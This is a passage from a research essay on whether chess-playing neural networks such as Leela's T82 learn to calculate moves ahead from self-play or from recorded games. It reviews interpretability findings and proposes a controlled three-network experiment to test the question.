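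This arrangement is common in the project, whose J networks also learned from recorded self-play games. Even the official self-play run T80 started this way. According to Leela Chess Zero's wiki, it began in April 2022 with a network that had already trained for about two million steps on data from an earlier run, T79.

Jenner and colleagues trained T82 further so that it would no longer need the preceding positions as input. That extra training can't have produced the look-ahead, because Sandmann and colleagues found the same effects in the original version.

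The Leela results are therefore evidence that a network can learn to look ahead from recorded games alone, not that on-policy data produces look-ahead. However, those games came from an earlier model that owed its strength to self-play, and they probably resembled the games T82 would play more than human games would. So a network doesn't have to train on its own games to look ahead, but some network's self-play may still be needed to make suitable data.

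Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports a seemingly relevant comparison between two networks, T2 and T80. It says that they have the same architecture and that reinforcement learning made T80 considerably better at the hardest puzzles. But it is unclear which networks these are, because Jenner and colleagues use the name T2 for their transformer, while the project's wiki describes T80 as mainly convolutional. Reinforcement learning could also have changed the labels along with the positions, and a better puzzle score wouldn't show that T80 looks ahead more.

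### Do a network's own positions force it to calculate?

Self-play may teach a network to look ahead because, as argued earlier, the network's own games keep exposing its latest mistakes. The network can reduce its penalty by storing good replies to recurring patterns, but in its own games it keeps reaching positions where some of those replies are wrong. A method for calculating ahead works in all of these positions, so after many rounds it reduces the penalty more than a growing list of patterns would.

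Suppose, for example, that stored patterns give the wrong move in 2% of positions from expert games and 10% of positions from the network's own games, and that look-ahead would correct half of the mistakes in each. Look-ahead would then improve the network's answer in 1% of the expert positions and 5% of the network's own, so training on the network's own positions would reward look-ahead about five times as strongly.

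The argument depends on positions where stored replies fail, but these don't have to come from the network's own play. Most of the boards in ChessBench's test set never occurred in training, so a network that learns from many people's games also has to cope with new positions constantly. Leela Chess Zero's documentation recommends strong training games that also contain weaker moves, so that the network learns to avoid and exploit them, but other players' games can supply such moves too.

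When its replies fail, a network can learn more patterns instead of learning to calculate, as KataGo seems to have done in its training against ring attacks.

The rival argument is that labels made by search are enough to make a network look ahead if the positions vary widely. In the knight example, the search gives most of its simulations to the sacrifice only because it has found the checkmate. A network predicting this label in an unfamiliar position would benefit from finding the checkmate itself. If the positions are too varied for a manageable list of patterns to cover, calculation may be the easier way to predict the labels, no matter who played the games. T82 learned under roughly these conditions and does look ahead.

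But varied positions and correct labels don't guarantee look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general procedure. A small network may also lack the capacity to calculate. Even in a large network, the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can calculate, which may be why Cruz found so little trace of the player's fourth move.

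The two arguments lead to different predictions about a network trained on a varied archive of human games with engine labels. It should look ahead about as much as a network trained on its own play if varied positions and search labels are enough, but much less if look-ahead depends on training on positions from its own games.

### Networks without self-play, and agents without search labels

The largest ChessBench network, which learned from human games with engine labels, would be a good test of these predictions. Jenner and colleagues note that it is similar in architecture and strength to the Leela network they studied, and they think it may also have learned to look ahead. There seems to be no published look-ahead test of the ChessBench network, or of Maia, which learned from human moves.

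Such a test would take little computing time, since each of Jenner and colleagues' experiments took at most a few hours on a fast GPU. The ChessBench network receives a candidate move as input and predicts its score, so researchers could search its activations for the opponent's reply to that move and the player's next move. If they found these moves and showed that they affect the score, that would mean a network can learn to look ahead without training on its own games or expert games. If they found nothing, the cause could be the positions, the kind of label or the design of the network.

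Evidence from other tasks is more limited. Jenner and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues (2023), who could partly decode future words from a language model's activations at earlier points in the text but didn't focus on whether this information affects the choice of the current word. That model learned from existing text, not from its own output. Jenner and colleagues also mention a small transformer that learned an interpretable reasoning algorithm for finding paths in trees, a much simpler task than chess.

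Agents that learned to play Sokoban without search labels also provide evidence. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies that found planning inside Sokoban-playing networks: *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), and a study by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026). In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards it earns in its own attempts, without a program that simulates future moves. According to Sandmann and colleagues, both studies identified circuits and showed that they affect what the network does.

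| Network | Source of positions | Labels | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's T82 | An earlier model with search | Search's distribution over moves | Found |
| Sokoban agents | Their own attempts | Rewards | Found |
| Largest ChessBench network | Ordinary players' games | Stockfish's scores | Apparently untested |

These results suggest that learning to look ahead requires neither positions from the network's own play nor labels from a search. They don't show how much either one helps. The Sokoban agents' positions and rewards both came from their own attempts, so a fair comparison would need an identical network trained to copy expert solutions.

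Planning may also be easier to learn in Sokoban than in chess because Sokoban has no opponent whose replies the agent must anticipate. The network Taufeeque and colleagues studied was recurrent, so it can apply the same layers again at each time step and carry the results forward, whereas T82 has to finish its calculation in a single pass through 15 layers.

### The same labels on three sets of positions

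No published experiment seems to have varied the source of the positions, kept everything else fixed, and then measured look-ahead. Such an experiment would train three networks of the same design on the same number of distinct positions:

- The expert network would learn from games between strong engines.
- The archive network would learn from games between ordinary players.
- The on-policy network would learn from games it played itself, choosing its moves without search.

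The same engine would label every position with its search's distribution over moves, spending the same amount of time on each. The three sets should contain similar shares of openings, middlegames and endgames, since otherwise a network could do better just because it had seen more endgames. The on-policy network changes as it trains, so it would need new games in each round, and the other two networks should receive their positions on the same schedule. Training each network several times would also help, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

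If each set had as many positions as ChessBench, about 530 million, and each label took 0.05 seconds, a single processor would need 307 days to label one set. A hundred processors could label all three sets in about nine days. The on-policy network would have to play about 6.6 million games at 80 positions each, but raw networks choose moves quickly.

Researchers could measure look-ahead by repeating the patching, the cuts to attention weights and the probes on each network. Lichess puzzles come from human games and would favor the archive network, so the test should use equal numbers of puzzles from all three kinds of game. The main comparison should use puzzles that all three networks solve, because a network that solves only easy puzzles could otherwise appear to look ahead less. Each network may use different attention heads to look ahead, so the researchers would have to identify each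 network's heads on half of the puzzles and test those heads on the other half. They should also examine the moves decoded from the middle layers, since a network may find a winning move there that its final layer drops.

Separate tests would measure how well the networks play in unfamiliar positions. The networks could play the same opponents from Fischer random starts and after random opening moves. They could also choose moves in matched positions, some of which followed their own mistakes, and in positions where the opponent has left a queen that they can capture without losing anything in return. An engine would count their blunders.

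| On-policy network's look-ahead | Its play in unfamiliar positions | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the others' | Better | Own positions encourage look-ahead, and look-ahead may explain the better play |
| About the same | Better | Own positions teach useful patterns or judgments, but no extra calculation |
| Stronger | No better | The network calculates more, but other preferences override the result or the positions need something else |
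| About the same | No better | With good labels and enough variety, it matters little who played the games |

The expert and archive networks would need comparing too. If the archive network matched the on-policy network and both beat the expert network, variety would be the likely cause, since ordinary players' games contain many mistakes but not the network's own. If none of the three showed look-ahead, the experiment would provide little evidence about the effect of training positions, because the networks might be too small or have trained too briefly to learn it. Starting with a design like T82's would reduce that risk.

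If the on-policy network did better on both measures, researchers could test whether look-ahead was the reason by cutting the connections that carry information from future moves back to the present one. All three networks would then play from the unfamiliar positions again. If the on-policy network lost its advantage there but still played ordinary positions about as well as the others, look-ahead would be the likely source of the advantage. If it kept the advantage, it must have learned something else from its own games.
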